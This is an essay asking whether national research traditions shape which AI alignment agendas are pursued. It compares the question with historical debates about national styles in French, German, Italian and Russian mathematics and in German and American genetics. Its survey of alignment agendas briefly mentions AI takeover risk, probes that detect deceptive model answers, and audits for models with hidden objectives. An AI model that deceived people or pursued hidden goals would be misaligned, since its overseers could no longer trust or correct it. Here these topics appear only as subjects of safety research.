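# Do national research traditions shape which AI alignment agendas get pursued?

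## What the question asks and what would answer it

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems, including those more capable than people, pursue what their designers and users intend. It is part of AI safety, the wider field of preventing harm from AI. Most of the early alignment organisations were in the San Francisco Bay Area, Oxford and London. Their researchers have always worked on different agendas. An agenda is a line of research with its own problem and methods, and some account of how success would make AI safer.

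Historians of science have long argued over whether countries do mathematics and physics differently. The French scientist Pierre Duhem, writing during the First World War, was sure that the Germans did. A similar question about alignment is whether researchers would have chosen other agendas if the field had grown up in Paris, Tokyo or Moscow. If so, some promising approaches may be missing today because nobody with the right training was there to propose them.

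### The main families of agenda

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists dozens of agendas, with rough estimates of how many people work full-time on each. Five families of agendas matter most for this question.

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealised agents, their decisions and their beliefs. One of its problems is called "tiling". An AI system that can rewrite itself might end up with different goals, so theorists look for conditions under which an agent could modify itself and keep its goals. The work relies more on pen and paper than on computers.

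Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can record the activations for honest and deceptive answers and look for a direction in that space of numbers that separates the two. The resulting detector, called a probe, can monitor the model during use with little extra compute, but building one requires access to the model's internals.

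Scalable oversight covers methods that let people judge AI work that is too hard for them to check unaided. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge. Proponents hope that true claims are easier to defend convincingly than false ones, at least between very strong debaters. A judge who could never have found the answer would then still be able to pick the correct side.

Evaluations measure what AI systems can do or tend to do. The evaluator METR, for instance, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task it can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. An evaluation doesn't make a system safer by itself, but it helps developers and governments see which precautions they already need.

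The last family aims at formal guarantees. In one design, a "gatekeeper" sits between a powerful AI system and the world and lets through only actions that come with a proof of safety. The proof is relative to a written specification and a mathematical model of the world, and the hard part is writing them. Some researchers seek a weaker guarantee, a proof that a safety process would work in the limit, given enough data, training and network capacity.

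These families differ greatly in size. Arb Research estimated that reverse-engineering neural networks had 100 to 200 full-time workers and tiling had between one and ten. (The largest group in the review, more than 500 people who adjust the behaviour of models at AI companies, falls outside all five families.) Small numbers make it hard to infer the influence of traditions from where people work. If one of an agenda's five researchers moves from Berkeley to London, a fifth of the world's work on it changes country without any change in research traditions.

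The word "alignment" is also ambiguous. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three uses of it. Some researchers call a system aligned when it reliably does what its users ask. Others mean that its use does not create or worsen harmful social trends. A third group uses the word for preventing very capable systems from pursuing ends that people would reject, and the outcome they fear is an AI takeover. People worried about takeover first used the phrase "AI alignment" around 2016, and academics and companies then adopted it for broader purposes.

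People use the word "alignment" in ways that can conflict. Someone who cares about reliable service would count work that makes a model hallucinate less as alignment, but someone worried about AI takeover may object that it makes a possibly hostile system more competent. So if one country published twice as many "alignment" papers as another, we would have to check that authors in both countries meant the same thing by the word before comparing the counts.

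### Countries, schools and methods

A research tradition consists of problems, methods and standards of good work that people pass on through training and institutions. National style is the stronger claim that work in one country shares features that set it apart from work on the same subject elsewhere. A tradition can exist in a single laboratory, or across ten countries, without any national style.

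Historians use "style" loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Style* (2009) clarifies the usage with the philosopher Jean Gayon's distinction between local and methodological styles. Local styles belong to particular groups, schools or nations. Methodological styles are ways of working, such as axiomatic proof or the statistical analysis of populations, that aren't tied to any place.

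For alignment, the local kind needs splitting again, because a school is much smaller than a country. Servos (1993), in *Research Schools and Their Histories*, quotes the historian Gerald Geison's definition, by then standard, of a school as a small group of mature scientists who pursue a fairly coherent programme alongside advanced students, in constant direct contact at one institution. Rival schools can coexist for generations within one specialty, and presumably within one country.

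Debate shows how easy it is to confuse the three. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and at Google DeepMind work on it, and both employers are based in London. But their theoretical tools come largely from complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or interaction a computation needs, which students learn all over the world. Calling debate a British agenda would treat a method and a couple of teams as if they represented a country.

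The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes most mathematical styles as wider than any nation or school but narrower than a universal method, such as the conceptual and computational approaches to algebraic number theory. Alignment may be similar. The divide between researchers who want to prove theorems and those who want to look inside trained models could well exist within every country that has both groups.

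### The causal claim and its rivals

The causal claim to test is that education and institutions particular to a country lead researchers there towards certain agendas, and that similar researchers who trained elsewhere, with the same money, employers and technology, would have chosen different agendas. Data on which agendas researchers in each country pursue cannot establish this, because at least five other explanations would produce the same pattern.

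One alternative explanation is the personal influence of founders. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces modern alignment to Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Many prominent researchers say his writings, including a long work of Harry Potter fan fiction, led them to join the field. If one author recruited so many of them, his interests could easily be mistaken for Californian or American ones.

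A large donor can also make distant groups resemble each other, or lead one city to specialize. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen describes a second line of descent through the foundation Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and through effective altruism, a movement that took many of its core ideas from Oxford philosophy.

Harwood's *Styles of Scientific Thought* counts funding patterns as part of a national style. In alignment, where a few donors had so much influence, that would settle the question by definition. A fairer rule is to count funding as evidence for national traditions when it follows the lasting habits of a country's institutions, and as evidence for the rival explanation when it reflects one foundation's choice.

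Another possible explanation is that employers and computing power, rather than national traditions, shape which agendas get pursued. Transformer suggests that AI research may have inevitably moved out of universities, since commercial AI demanded more resources than they could provide. Researchers without access to a large model can hardly pursue some agendas, whatever they learned as students.

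A city's agendas partly reflect who could move there and who was reading the English-language forums where much of the field's discussion took place. Researchers who move to another country may bring their tradition with them or lose it in a new workplace. Language also limits the evidence. Arb Research drew on papers, Alignment Forum posts and a year of Twitter, so it probably underrepresents work that circulates mainly in Chinese or Japanese.

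Finally, AI itself changed, and the mix of safety work changed with it. *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis of 323 documented events from 2005 to June 2026, classifies 67% of events in 2005–2013 as foundational and strategic work, compared with 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety work rose to about 60%. The early period contains only nine events, and the author warns that the counts reflect what was included in the collection, not everything that happened, but the direction of the change is believable. This complicates national comparisons because a country that entered the field in 2023 will look more experimental than one that entered in 2005, even if the two have identical traditions.

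### Three tests

Answering the question requires checking whether a national difference remains after accounting for rival explanations. Harwood's book contrasts German and American geneticists. In a review titled *Jonathan Harwood, Styles of scientific thought*, Guil Winchester objected that the research programmes being compared had largely followed one another in time. Harwood had also sampled the Germans from their own publications, but for the Americans he relied on later histories that focused on their early work. Winchester proposed comparing groups from the same period, chosen by the same criteria.

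*The Peculiarities of the Americans* (1991) argues that a trait found across all Western countries cannot be the national attribute of one of them, so a claim of national style has to rest on a marked difference of degree. It also argues that historians' prior assumptions largely determine whether they find a national style at all. That is a good reason to define the categories before looking at the countries.

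Another test is whether the difference between countries persists when people or funders change. If the work stops when a founder leaves, the founder was probably the explanation. There is a more lasting cause if newcomers with other funding take up the same kind of problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that mobility and email make it harder for national styles to thrive, though special political conditions can preserve one.

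Alignment has had several natural breaks of this sort. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 cut off a major source of grants, and MIRI turned from technical research to policy and communications in 2024. But an agenda's persistence proves little unless the employer also changes, since a company can keep an agenda going through any amount of staff turnover.

**Transmission.** Can a national tradition's influence be traced through training or institutions, such as a course, a supervisor or a seminar? Servos describes research schools as carriers of tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working next to each other, and suggests that the schools may preserve national styles this way. But he thought historians had not properly established what such schools teach. He guessed that laboratory technique is a small part of it and that guidance on which problems matter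 counts for more.

A doctorate from Paris is therefore weak evidence, because it shows only that the person was exposed to ideas there. Tracing the influence requires identifying a particular problem or standard of proof that the person learned there and later brought to alignment. Even then, the source may be a single seminar, which would be evidence for the influence of a research school but not of a country.

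### A worked example: interpretability in San Francisco

There is plenty of evidence, for example, that interpretability is strong in San Francisco. *A genealogy of AI safety* dates the mechanistic branch, which tries to recover the algorithm a network has learned, to the "Circuits" work that Chris Olah published in March 2020. The genealogy counts roughly 34 papers on the subject in that year and 657 in 2025. Olah now leads interpretability at Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco.

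Someone who believes in national traditions can say that American scientists like to take working things apart, and someone who believes in founders will point to Olah. Funding is also a possible explanation, although the same analysis finds only about $1 million in interpretability grants and some 37 times the attention that sum would predict. Grant records leave out the investors' money that companies spend on their own teams. The city also has the employers with the large models, and it attracts people who already wanted to do this work. There was also much less reason to study the inside of a large neural network before such networks came to dominate AI.

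All six accounts fit the remark equally well, which makes it useless as evidence for any of them. Other facts would separate them.

| Explanation | A fact that would favour it |
|---|---|
| National tradition | Researchers who trained in the US choose interpretability more often than their colleagues do, even at the same employer abroad |
| Founders' ideas | The work follows Olah's collaborators from one employer to the next |
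| Funders' choices | The amount of work rises or falls soon after the money does |
| Employers and computing power | Researchers of any background take it up on joining a company with large models, and drop it on leaving |
| Language and migration | Researchers had already chosen it before they moved to the city |
| Changes in AI | It grew in the same years in places with no ties to San Francisco |

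The most informative cases are people who trained in one country and work in another. If someone studied and works in California, researchers cannot separate the university's influence from the employer's, and a larger sample of such people would not help.

A difference between cities can also be smaller than it first appears. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking activations into readable parts, and gave them lower priority. It then argued for a "pragmatic" interpretability aimed at concrete safety problems. Anthropic published detailed tracings of the circuits inside its models. But Arb Research lists Anthropic staff under the pragmatic heading too, along with an Anthropic-led project on auditing models for hidden objectives, so the two labs' work doesn't show a simple contrast between British practicality and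 Californian ambition.

### Studies that come close

No published study appears to have tested directly whether national traditions shape the choice of alignment agendas. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) comes closest in method. It compares six countries' specialisation across AI research as a whole, rather than in alignment, and examines path dependence, the tendency of earlier work to limit or favour later work. A country's existing strength in related topics seems to affect which new ones it specialises in. This is consistent with the influence of a national tradition, but equally consistent with that of a stable set of employers.

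*Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) compares language-model research in the United States, China and the United Kingdom. The three countries share core topics but differ more in applications, with robotics prominent in the US and multimodal systems in China. The paper presents distinct national interests only as a hypothesis for why they differ.

Work on the culture of AI safety has studied the research community rather than individual countries. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) discusses a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who studied the field's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They described a close-knit community that had its own jargon and relied heavily on trust and reputation, and they saw a risk of intellectual monoculture. Forums and prize competitions are open to people in many countries, so this culture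 could make researchers in Oxford and Berkeley more like each other than like compatriots in the next department.

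## Historical studies of mathematics in France, Germany, Italy and Russia

### Duhem on English and French minds

Duhem, a physicist who taught in Bordeaux for most of his career, was comparing national minds well before the First World War. In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), he distinguished broad but shallow scientific minds, which can keep many concrete details in view at once, from deep but narrow ones, which prefer to deduce everything from a few abstract principles. He called the broad kind English and the deep kind French.

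Hernández Márquez (2017), in *Was Pierre Duhem an Esprit de finesse?*, describes what this meant for method. English physicists built mechanical models, and Lord Kelvin held that nobody could understand a phenomenon without one. Physicists on the Continent wanted theories arranged like Euclid's geometry, with stated axioms and every result deduced from them. James Clerk Maxwell particularly annoyed Duhem, because Maxwell had added a new quantity, the displacement current, to the theory of electricity before any solid experiment required it. (It is now a standard part of physics, and it led Maxwell to the idea that light is an electromagnetic wave.)

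From the start, the national labels only loosely matched nationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem* points out that Duhem's model of the broad, "English" mind was Napoleon and his model of the deep, "French" mind was Newton. Duhem used "English" to name a method he thought was common in England, and he complained that it was catching on in France and Germany.

### The wartime lectures

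In February and March 1915, Duhem gave four lectures on German science to Catholic students in Bordeaux. In *La science allemande*, Duhem (1915) argued that Germans excelled at long, rigorous chains of deduction but often lacked intuition. He borrowed Pascal's distinction between the geometrical mind, which draws conclusions from axioms, and the subtle mind, which picks good axioms and notices when a conclusion makes no sense.

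Duhem's best example was Karl Weierstrass, who taught in Berlin. Mathematicians had trusted their intuition that an unbroken curve must have a definite slope at most points, and some had published supposed proofs. Weierstrass constructed an unbroken curve that has no slope anywhere. Duhem fully credited German rigour with clearing up errors like this one. But he thought Weierstrass's successors had gone on to fill gaps that no sensible reader would mind, and were killing the desire to discover anything.

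Duhem was harsher about geometry. Bernhard Riemann had treated a point as a list of numbers, of any length, and distance as a formula involving those numbers. Duhem thought this was algebra disconnected from what everyone knows about space. The example was unlucky, because Einstein completed general relativity later that year and based it on Riemann's geometry.

The war affects how we should read all this. Ninety-three prominent German intellectuals signed a manifesto in October 1914 defending their country's conduct, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on mathematical style places Duhem's book among the replies by French scientists. Duhem was open about his purpose, telling the students, "My combat station has been assigned to me. I accept it" (translation in Duhem 1996, *Essays in the History and Philosophy of Science*).

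Even so, Duhem's lectures were not only abuse. *Pierre Duhem as Propagandist* notes that in 1894 he had urged every young French physics teacher to own the lectures of the German physicist Franz Neumann. In 1915 he still thought French and German science each needed the other to correct its faults.

The war's influence shows in how Duhem's categories changed. As Hernández Márquez observes, Duhem considered the subtle mind English in 1906 and disapproved of it, but by 1915 he considered it French and admired it. In 1906 he had also grouped the French and Germans together as lovers of abstract theory, whereas by 1915 he treated them as opposites. Science in the three countries had not changed that much in nine years, but Britain had become an ally and Germany the enemy.

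Duhem also made his claim very hard to test. He wrote that judgments about a people's mind are often right but never universally true, and that the greatest scientists, such as Newton and Gauss, show no national character. In his view, national traits appear only in the defects of science, so they should be easiest to see in second-rate work. This is reasonable as a claim about averages, but testing it requires a sample of ordinary mathematicians, and Duhem mostly discussed famous ones like Weierstrass and Riemann. He also admitted that a Frenchman, Augustin Cauchy, had begun the drive for rigour, and that a German, Felix Klein, was defending intuition against it.

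### Hilbert, Poincaré and Klein

Klein also fits awkwardly into a much better history, *Moderne—Sprache—Mathematik* (1990), in which the German historian Herbert Mehrtens described a conflict among mathematicians around 1900. The "moderns", led by David Hilbert in Göttingen, treated mathematics as a formal language that needs no outside support. On this view, the words "point" and "line" can refer to anything that satisfies the axioms, and the main requirement is that the axioms don't contradict each other. The "counter-moderns" thought this turned mathematics into an empty game with symbols. They believed that mathematics has a subject matter, which mathematicians know through intuition.

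Mehrtens recognized that the conflict was not between Germany and France, even though the leading French mathematician, Henri Poincaré, was a counter-modern. He counted Klein as a counter-modern close to Poincaré, and another of his main examples, L. E. J. Brouwer, was Dutch. *Klein vs Mehrtens (2018)* quotes Klein's view that logical deduction can never exhaust mathematics and that "intuition has its special province". Klein and Hilbert were both German and worked in the same department in Göttingen, but they disagreed about what mathematics was.

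Later historians also doubt the division into two camps. Gray (2024), in *Poincaré and counter-modernism*, argues that Poincaré doesn't fit in either. He distrusted attempts to found mathematics on set theory and had little interest in axioms. But he was comfortable with non-Euclidean geometry, used Georg Cantor's ideas about infinite sets early on, and helped create algebraic topology, one of the most abstract subjects of the twentieth century. Klein is also hard to place because, as *Klein vs Mehrtens* points out, he advanced the careers of Emmy Noether and Ernst Zermelo, both thorough moderns.

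Gray thinks part of the trouble is that he and Mehrtens paid too little attention to the mathematics and relied heavily on polemical and philosophical essays, in which mathematicians exaggerated their differences. Sorting alignment researchers by their manifestos rather than by their research risks the same mistake.

Gray still accepts one national difference, which is that the division between pure and applied mathematics was sharper in Germany than in France. Much of the best French work was in analysis, the rigorous form of calculus, and moved easily between theory and physics. Gray traces the German attitude partly to the leading mathematicians in and around Göttingen, who promoted a strict definition of pure mathematics, so the national habit may have begun as the policy of one strong department.

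### Bieberbach's racial doctrine

In 1933 Nazi students in Göttingen forced out Edmund Landau, a Jewish number theorist. Ludwig Bieberbach, a professor in Berlin, tried to justify their actions in papers from 1934, claiming that race determines mathematical style. He said that Germans did mathematics intuitively and stayed close to real objects, while Jewish and "Latin" mathematicians played with empty formalism.

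Bieberbach criticized how Landau introduced the number π, and presented such approaches as foreign to the German spirit. Landau defined the cosine by an infinite sum and then defined π as twice the smallest positive number at which the cosine is zero, rather than starting from circles. The definition is correct, and it lets a textbook develop trigonometry without relying on pictures.

Bieberbach treated rigour as un-German, although Duhem had called the same kind of rigour typically German. His scheme therefore put several great mathematicians on the wrong side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy singles out Weierstrass, Leonhard Euler and Hilbert as cases where he had to bend his classification. He needed all three on the German side, though Weierstrass was famous for rigour and Hilbert for formal axioms, and exceptions this large leave very little of the classification intact.

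| Work | Intuitive or "subtle" minds | Deductive minds |
|---|---|---|
| *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*, 1906 | English | French and German |
| *La science allemande*, 1915 | French | German |
| Bieberbach's papers, 1934 | German | Jewish and "Latin" |

Over 28 years, two writers attributed roughly the same trait, "intuition", to three different nations. This was easier to do because they used the word slightly differently each time.

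Landau was born in Berlin and studied there. If training and institutions form a mathematician, he was as German as anyone in the country. Bieberbach could call him foreign only by judging him on ancestry instead of education, so his claim was not about research traditions. Vagelli (2024), in *Styles of Science and the Pluralist Turn*, describes how nineteenth-century writers on art had already linked style to national character and race, for instance by calling Gothic the native style of the "Northern races". Historians who write about national styles today mean local cultures and reject the racial theory, but they have good reason to be careful with the word "style".

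### Italian algebraic geometry

The Italian school of algebraic geometry is much stronger evidence of a real local difference. Algebraic geometry studies shapes defined by polynomial equations, such as the sphere. From the 1890s Guido Castelnuovo and Federigo Enriques, joined later by Francesco Severi, made Italy the world centre of the subject. Their greatest achievement was a classification of algebraic surfaces, which geometers still use in a modernised form.

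Their proofs relied on a trained sense of how shapes behave when they move. For example, suppose a geometer wants to know how many lines touch all four of a set of lines in space that are in no special arrangement. The direct calculation is messy, so the geometer slides the lines until the first two cross at a point P and the other two cross at a point Q. Now there are only two solutions: the line through P and Q, and the line where the plane containing the first pair meets the plane containing the second pair. The geometer then argues that the number of solutions can't change while the lines slide back, so the answer to the original problem is also two (if we count solutions with complex coordinates).

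The weak point is the claim that the number of solutions can't change. Two solutions might merge as the lines move, or the special arrangement might have infinitely many. Neither happens in this problem, but in harder ones geometers had to judge whether the claim held, and the Italians were very good at this. Castelnuovo and Enriques worked almost experimentally. Castelnuovo later recalled that they had built up an imaginary collection of surfaces in two display cases, one for those that behaved well and one for those that didn't, and had tested their conjectures against them.

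This style wasn't purely Italian even at the start. The German mathematician Hermann Schubert had made arguments like the four-lines one famous in the 1870s, and Severi later tried to make them more rigorous.

The Italian school's judgment sometimes failed. Enriques published a true theorem about families of curves on a surface, but his proof had a gap, and Poincaré was the first to prove it, using analysis. Other claims were false. In 1946 Severi claimed to have proved that a surface of degree six can have at most 52 nodes, which are points where the surface looks like two cones meeting at their tips. Fifty years later Wolf Barth found such a surface with 65. By then geometers had long stopped trusting the school's later work, because outsiders couldn't tell which arguments were sound.

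The Italians differed from others in what they accepted as a proof, and the difference lasted for two generations. The historian Aldo Brigaglia, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a working style and methodology that was based mainly in Italy but had representatives elsewhere, so he does not consider it strictly national.

Oscar Zariski, a member of the Italian school of algebraic geometry, was born in the Russian Empire and took his doctorate in Rome under Castelnuovo. He left for Baltimore in 1927, and while writing a book on algebraic surfaces there, he became convinced that many of the school's proofs were inadequate. He spent years rebuilding the subject with modern algebra, some of which he learned from Noether, by then a refugee in the United States.

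Zariski kept the problems he had learned in Rome but gave up the standard of proof used there. This fits Servos's guess that schools mainly teach people which problems matter. It also means that anyone looking for inherited traditions in alignment should examine problems and methods separately, since a researcher who moves abroad may keep one and drop the other.

### Set theory in Paris and Moscow

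The historian Loren Graham and the mathematician Jean-Michel Kantor made a bolder claim about France and Russia between 1890 and 1930, most fully in their book *Naming Infinity* (2009). Around 1900 three mathematicians in Paris, Émile Borel, René Baire and Henri Lebesgue, used Cantor's theory of infinite sets to study functions. They then became uneasy about claiming that a set exists without being able to say which things belong to it. Mathematicians in Moscow, above all Dmitri Egorov and his student Nikolai Luzin, took up the subject and developed it further.

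Graham and Kantor explain the difference partly by religion. The French mathematicians' rationalist education made them suspicious of objects they couldn't define clearly. Egorov, Luzin and their friend Pavel Florensky, a mathematician who became a priest, were sympathetic to Name Worshipping, a Russian Orthodox movement. Its followers believed that God is present in his name when a worshipper repeats it in prayer. According to Graham and Kantor, people who thought that naming God made him present found it natural to think that naming a set made it real enough to study.

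There is good evidence for the beliefs and the friendships. Letters show that Florensky helped Luzin through a severe personal crisis that began in 1905, and Luzin's notes on sets return to the idea of naming. It is harder to show that the beliefs led to the theorems. Lebesgue had also written about what it means to "name" a mathematical object, and Luzin studied in Paris, so he could have picked up the idea without any theology. One of the school's first great successes began when Luzin's student Mikhail Suslin noticed a mistake in a paper of Lebesgue's, which any careful reader might have done.

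Work outside Russia is a further problem. In 1916 Felix Hausdorff in Germany and Pavel Alexandrov in Moscow independently proved the same important theorem about the sizes of sets. Warsaw became another centre of set theory after the First World War, and Name Worshipping played no part there. Wacław Sierpiński, one of its founders, had spent part of the war in Moscow working with Luzin, so personal contact explains Warsaw's link to Moscow well enough. Graham and Kantor's evidence suggests that religion helped a few people keep going when others hesitated, and they didn't claim that it was necessary for the discoveries.

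Luzin's seminar explains more of what came next. Its members included Alexandrov and Andrei Kolmogorov, who went on to lead much of Soviet mathematics under a government that persecuted their teachers' faith. Once Luzin had students, the Moscow school no longer depended on the religious ideas, whether or not they had helped start it.

A later Russian example might better support the idea of a national style. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a Russian way of doing algebraic geometry and representation theory (the study of symmetry using matrices), which the mathematician Robert MacPherson thinks historians should investigate. Soviet mathematicians could rarely travel abroad, and many emigrated after 1991. Comparing their work before and after the move would come close to the experiment needed to answer the alignment question, but nobody seems to have done this.

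### Bourbaki

In 1934 and 1935 a handful of young French mathematicians, nearly all of them former students of the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, began to write a textbook together under the pseudonym Nicolas Bourbaki. It grew into a series of volumes in which they tried to rebuild much of mathematics from axioms, starting with sets and general structures and reaching familiar objects such as the real numbers only later. Members read drafts aloud and attacked them until everyone agreed, so the books read as if one person had written them.

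Claude Chevalley, one of the founders of Bourbaki, described the change the group wanted in a 1935 article on mathematical style, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. Weierstrass's generation had built up mathematics from the real numbers and relied heavily on inequalities. Mathematicians working in the newer style identify the properties a proof needs, take those as axioms, and prove the theorem for everything that has them. Chevalley presented this as a change between periods and didn't call either style French or German.

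Much of the new approach came from Germany, through Hilbert and the algebra that Noether and her circle developed in Göttingen. Bourbaki made it standard in French mathematics and then spread it abroad. Two of the group's founders, Chevalley and André Weil, spent years at American universities, and by the 1960s students in many countries were learning from Bourbaki's books or from textbooks that imitated them. Gray notes that Poincaré's reputation was low when the group was most influential, because he had cared so little about axioms, and that it rose again as the group's influence declined.

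In 1915 Duhem told his students that the French were impatient with the slowness of rigorous deduction. Within about forty years, outsiders commonly saw French mathematics as the most abstract and axiomatic in the world. A national mind can hardly have caused both the impatience Duhem described and the later abstraction.

France's centralised education system sent many of the most promising students to one small school in Paris, where the future members of Bourbaki met, and later helped a few of them influence what the whole country taught. This explains how the style spread so quickly, but not why it was this style rather than another. France's present specialisation in mathematical AI topics could likewise result from such institutions rather than from a French way of thinking.

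### Which differences lasted

The cases in Rome and Moscow show that mathematicians in different places can work differently for decades, and that these differences can affect what research gets done. The philosopher Gilles-Gaston Granger (summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) used complex numbers as an example. A teacher can introduce them as pairs of real numbers, as operations that rotate and stretch arrows, or as a certain kind of matrix. All three versions describe the same structure, but pairs make addition obvious and rotations make multiplication obvious. Each version therefore suggests different next questions, so two groups that agree on every theorem can still end up with different research programmes.

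Nations are rarely the right unit for explaining these differences. Gayon's local styles can belong to a research group or a nation, but in mathematics the evidence for groups is better. We can identify who taught Zariski and Alexandrov and which problems those teachers passed on. Duhem and Bieberbach looked for a national mind behind such facts, but the traits they described were assigned to different countries as the politics changed.

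National governments and institutions still mattered to nearly all of these groups. The École Normale brought Bourbaki's founders together, the Nazis drove Noether to America, and Soviet travel rules kept Russian mathematicians working mostly with one another. A national explanation for an alignment agenda is therefore most believable when it identifies a specific institution or policy, such as a school, a law or a funding system, and shows whom it brought together or kept apart.

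## Historical studies of physics and genetics in Germany and the United States

Genetics between the world wars is a good place to look for such institutions, because German and American geneticists worked on the same new science but tended to choose different problems. The historian Jonathan Harwood spent years studying why. In *Denkstile in der Genetik*, Harwood (1988) traces his interest to Paul Forman's claim that quantum mechanics emerged in Germany in the 1920s because of conditions peculiar to German society after the First World War. He thought the argument needed more systematic sociology, and he tried it out on genetics, which he knew better than physics.

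### Gene maps and embryos

Between 1910 and 1915, Thomas Hunt Morgan's group in New York worked out how to map genes using fruit flies. Genes on the same chromosome tend to pass to offspring together, but paired chromosomes swap pieces when an egg or sperm forms. The farther apart two genes are, the more likely a swap is to separate them. If 1% of the offspring show a new combination of two traits, the genes for those traits are one unit apart on the map. The group could therefore put genes they couldn't see in order along a chromosome by crossing flies and counting the offspring with new combinations of traits.

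Most German geneticists thought this left out the interesting part. An animal's skin cells and nerve cells carry the same chromosomes but develop differently, and a gene map doesn't explain why. According to *Buchbesprechungen*, Hartl's review of Harwood's 1993 book, researchers such as Richard Goldschmidt and Alfred Kühn preferred to study how genes act during development. They also asked whether the cytoplasm, the part of a cell outside its nucleus, has its own heredity. Morgan thought it far better to work on tractable problems, such as the structure of the hereditary material. The Germans took on harder questions than the Americans and had to speculate more to answer them.

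Geneticists in the two countries differed similarly over evolution. Many Americans between the wars took little interest in it or held oversimplified views, while several Germans tried to reconcile genetics with the fossil record and the geographical distribution of species. Harwood considered it typical that broadly educated biologists later combined genetics and evolution into one theory. Hartl names Theodosius Dobzhansky, Julian Huxley, Bernhard Rensch and Sewall Wright among them. Only Rensch was German, and Wright was American, so the list is better evidence that a broad education mattered than that a German one did.

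### Chairs, fees and private money

Harwood attributed much of the contrast to how universities worked. American universities regularly grew by founding new departments, which made room for new specialties. German universities grew mainly by giving more money to existing institutes, where the professor who held the chair limited what everyone else could study.

Teaching had a similar effect. German professors earned extra fees for lecturing, so established professors kept the basic, general courses and had to stay familiar with the whole subject. American professors left those courses to junior staff and taught their own specialities.

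The job market also influenced what geneticists studied. Young German geneticists who wanted a chair had to win one in zoology or botany, and their best strategy was to show what genetics could contribute to the main problems of those fields, development and evolution. Years spent mapping fly chromosomes would have done little to help them. American geneticists also depended much more on private funds and therefore cooperated more closely with agricultural institutions.

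An American who took a job in a German institute would have faced the same incentives, so Harwood's explanation doesn't depend on a distinctively German way of thinking. Pyenson (2002), in *Comparative History of Science*, cites the historian Christophe Charle's warning against circular explanations, such as that French intellectuals behave as they do because they are French. Harwood's explanation avoids this circularity because historians can check who paid for lectures and which chairs existed without first deciding what German science was like.

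Some of the evidence counts against Harwood. Guil Winchester, who also criticised how Harwood chose his samples, points out that only 8% of American members of the genetics society worked in genetics departments in 1930. The German society had over 20% more members in 1929 than the American one had in 1933. Genetics evidently didn't need its own departments to grow. These figures weaken the argument about departments more than the one about careers, because they don't show what the members worked on. A fly geneticist in an American zoology department may still have been freer to specialise than a colleague in Germany.

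### The same division inside Germany

Harwood had called the German style "comprehensive" and the American style "pragmatic". During a year in Berlin in 1987–88, he came to think that he had exaggerated the contrast and treated each side as too uniform. He now saw both styles within Germany.

Geneticists at German universities mostly fitted the comprehensive description. They worked on the classical problems, knew a lot about the rest of biology and the humanities, and believed that academics should stay above politics. Those at agricultural colleges tended to work on newer problems and had narrower knowledge of biology. They defended reductionism, the strategy of explaining a whole through its parts, and many were active in party politics. Harwood's model of the first group is Kühn, and his model of the second is Erwin Baur, an early supporter of the chromosome theory.

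Harwood connected the division to changes in German schools. The traditional Gymnasium taught the ideal of *Bildung*, the cultivation of the whole person through wide learning. From the late nineteenth century, newer kinds of secondary school competed with it, and their graduates were less attached to *Bildung* and less averse to technical and commercial work. Comprehensive geneticists typically came from educated middle-class families, and pragmatic ones from the lower or industrial middle class.

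Hartl even thought these backgrounds influenced which theories people believed. There was little good evidence about heredity in the cytoplasm. He said the comprehensive thinkers tended to accept a theory in which the cytoplasm acts as a whole, while the pragmatic ones preferred a theory of separate particles or rejected cytoplasmic heredity entirely.

The type of institution might explain a difference between two groups of Germans, since nationality cannot. Agricultural colleges and the agricultural institutions that American geneticists worked with both had an interest in breeding better crops and animals. Part of the national difference may therefore have arisen because a larger share of American geneticists worked close to agriculture. Comparing German and American agricultural colleges would test this. If their geneticists chose similar problems, the country would matter mainly because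 it affected what share of geneticists worked in each type of institution.

Winchester was not persuaded that class and schooling determined geneticists' research agendas. Baur was a pharmacist's son who gardened and Kühn was a doctor's son who read Goethe, but the pressing problems in genetics had also changed between 1905, when Baur taught his first course on the subject, and 1920, when Kühn entered the field. Other geneticists changed agendas in mid-career, which their upbringing can't explain. Goldschmidt was at first enthusiastic about Morgan's kind of genetics, and Baur's assistant Hans Nachtsheim moved from it to the development of rabbits.

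Morgan's group also took up broader questions after 1918. Winchester notes that Morgan's statements often didn't match what his laboratory was doing, and suspects that they partly shaped German contemporaries' view of American genetics, which was Harwood's starting point.

### Theorists and experimenters in one department

American physicists of the early twentieth century had a reputation for distrusting theory. The historian Stanley Goldberg argued that they judged relativity almost entirely by experiment, whereas many Europeans also gave weight to its simplicity and generality. The physicist and historian Silvan Schweber described American theorists between 1920 and 1950 as similarly empirical and pragmatic.

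Schweber's explanation was that American theorists and experimenters shared departments, while European theorists often had chairs or institutes of their own. A theorist in a shared department regularly hears which numbers the experimenters need. Experimenters also help decide whom the department hires, and they can presumably judge a successful prediction more easily than an elegant formalism.

The war then strengthened these habits. According to a Physics Today article on Schweber's work, theorists learned from radar and the atomic bomb project to "get the numbers out" and not get distracted by formal niceties. After the war, the government paid for conferences and postdoctoral posts, which helped the same generation train its successors.

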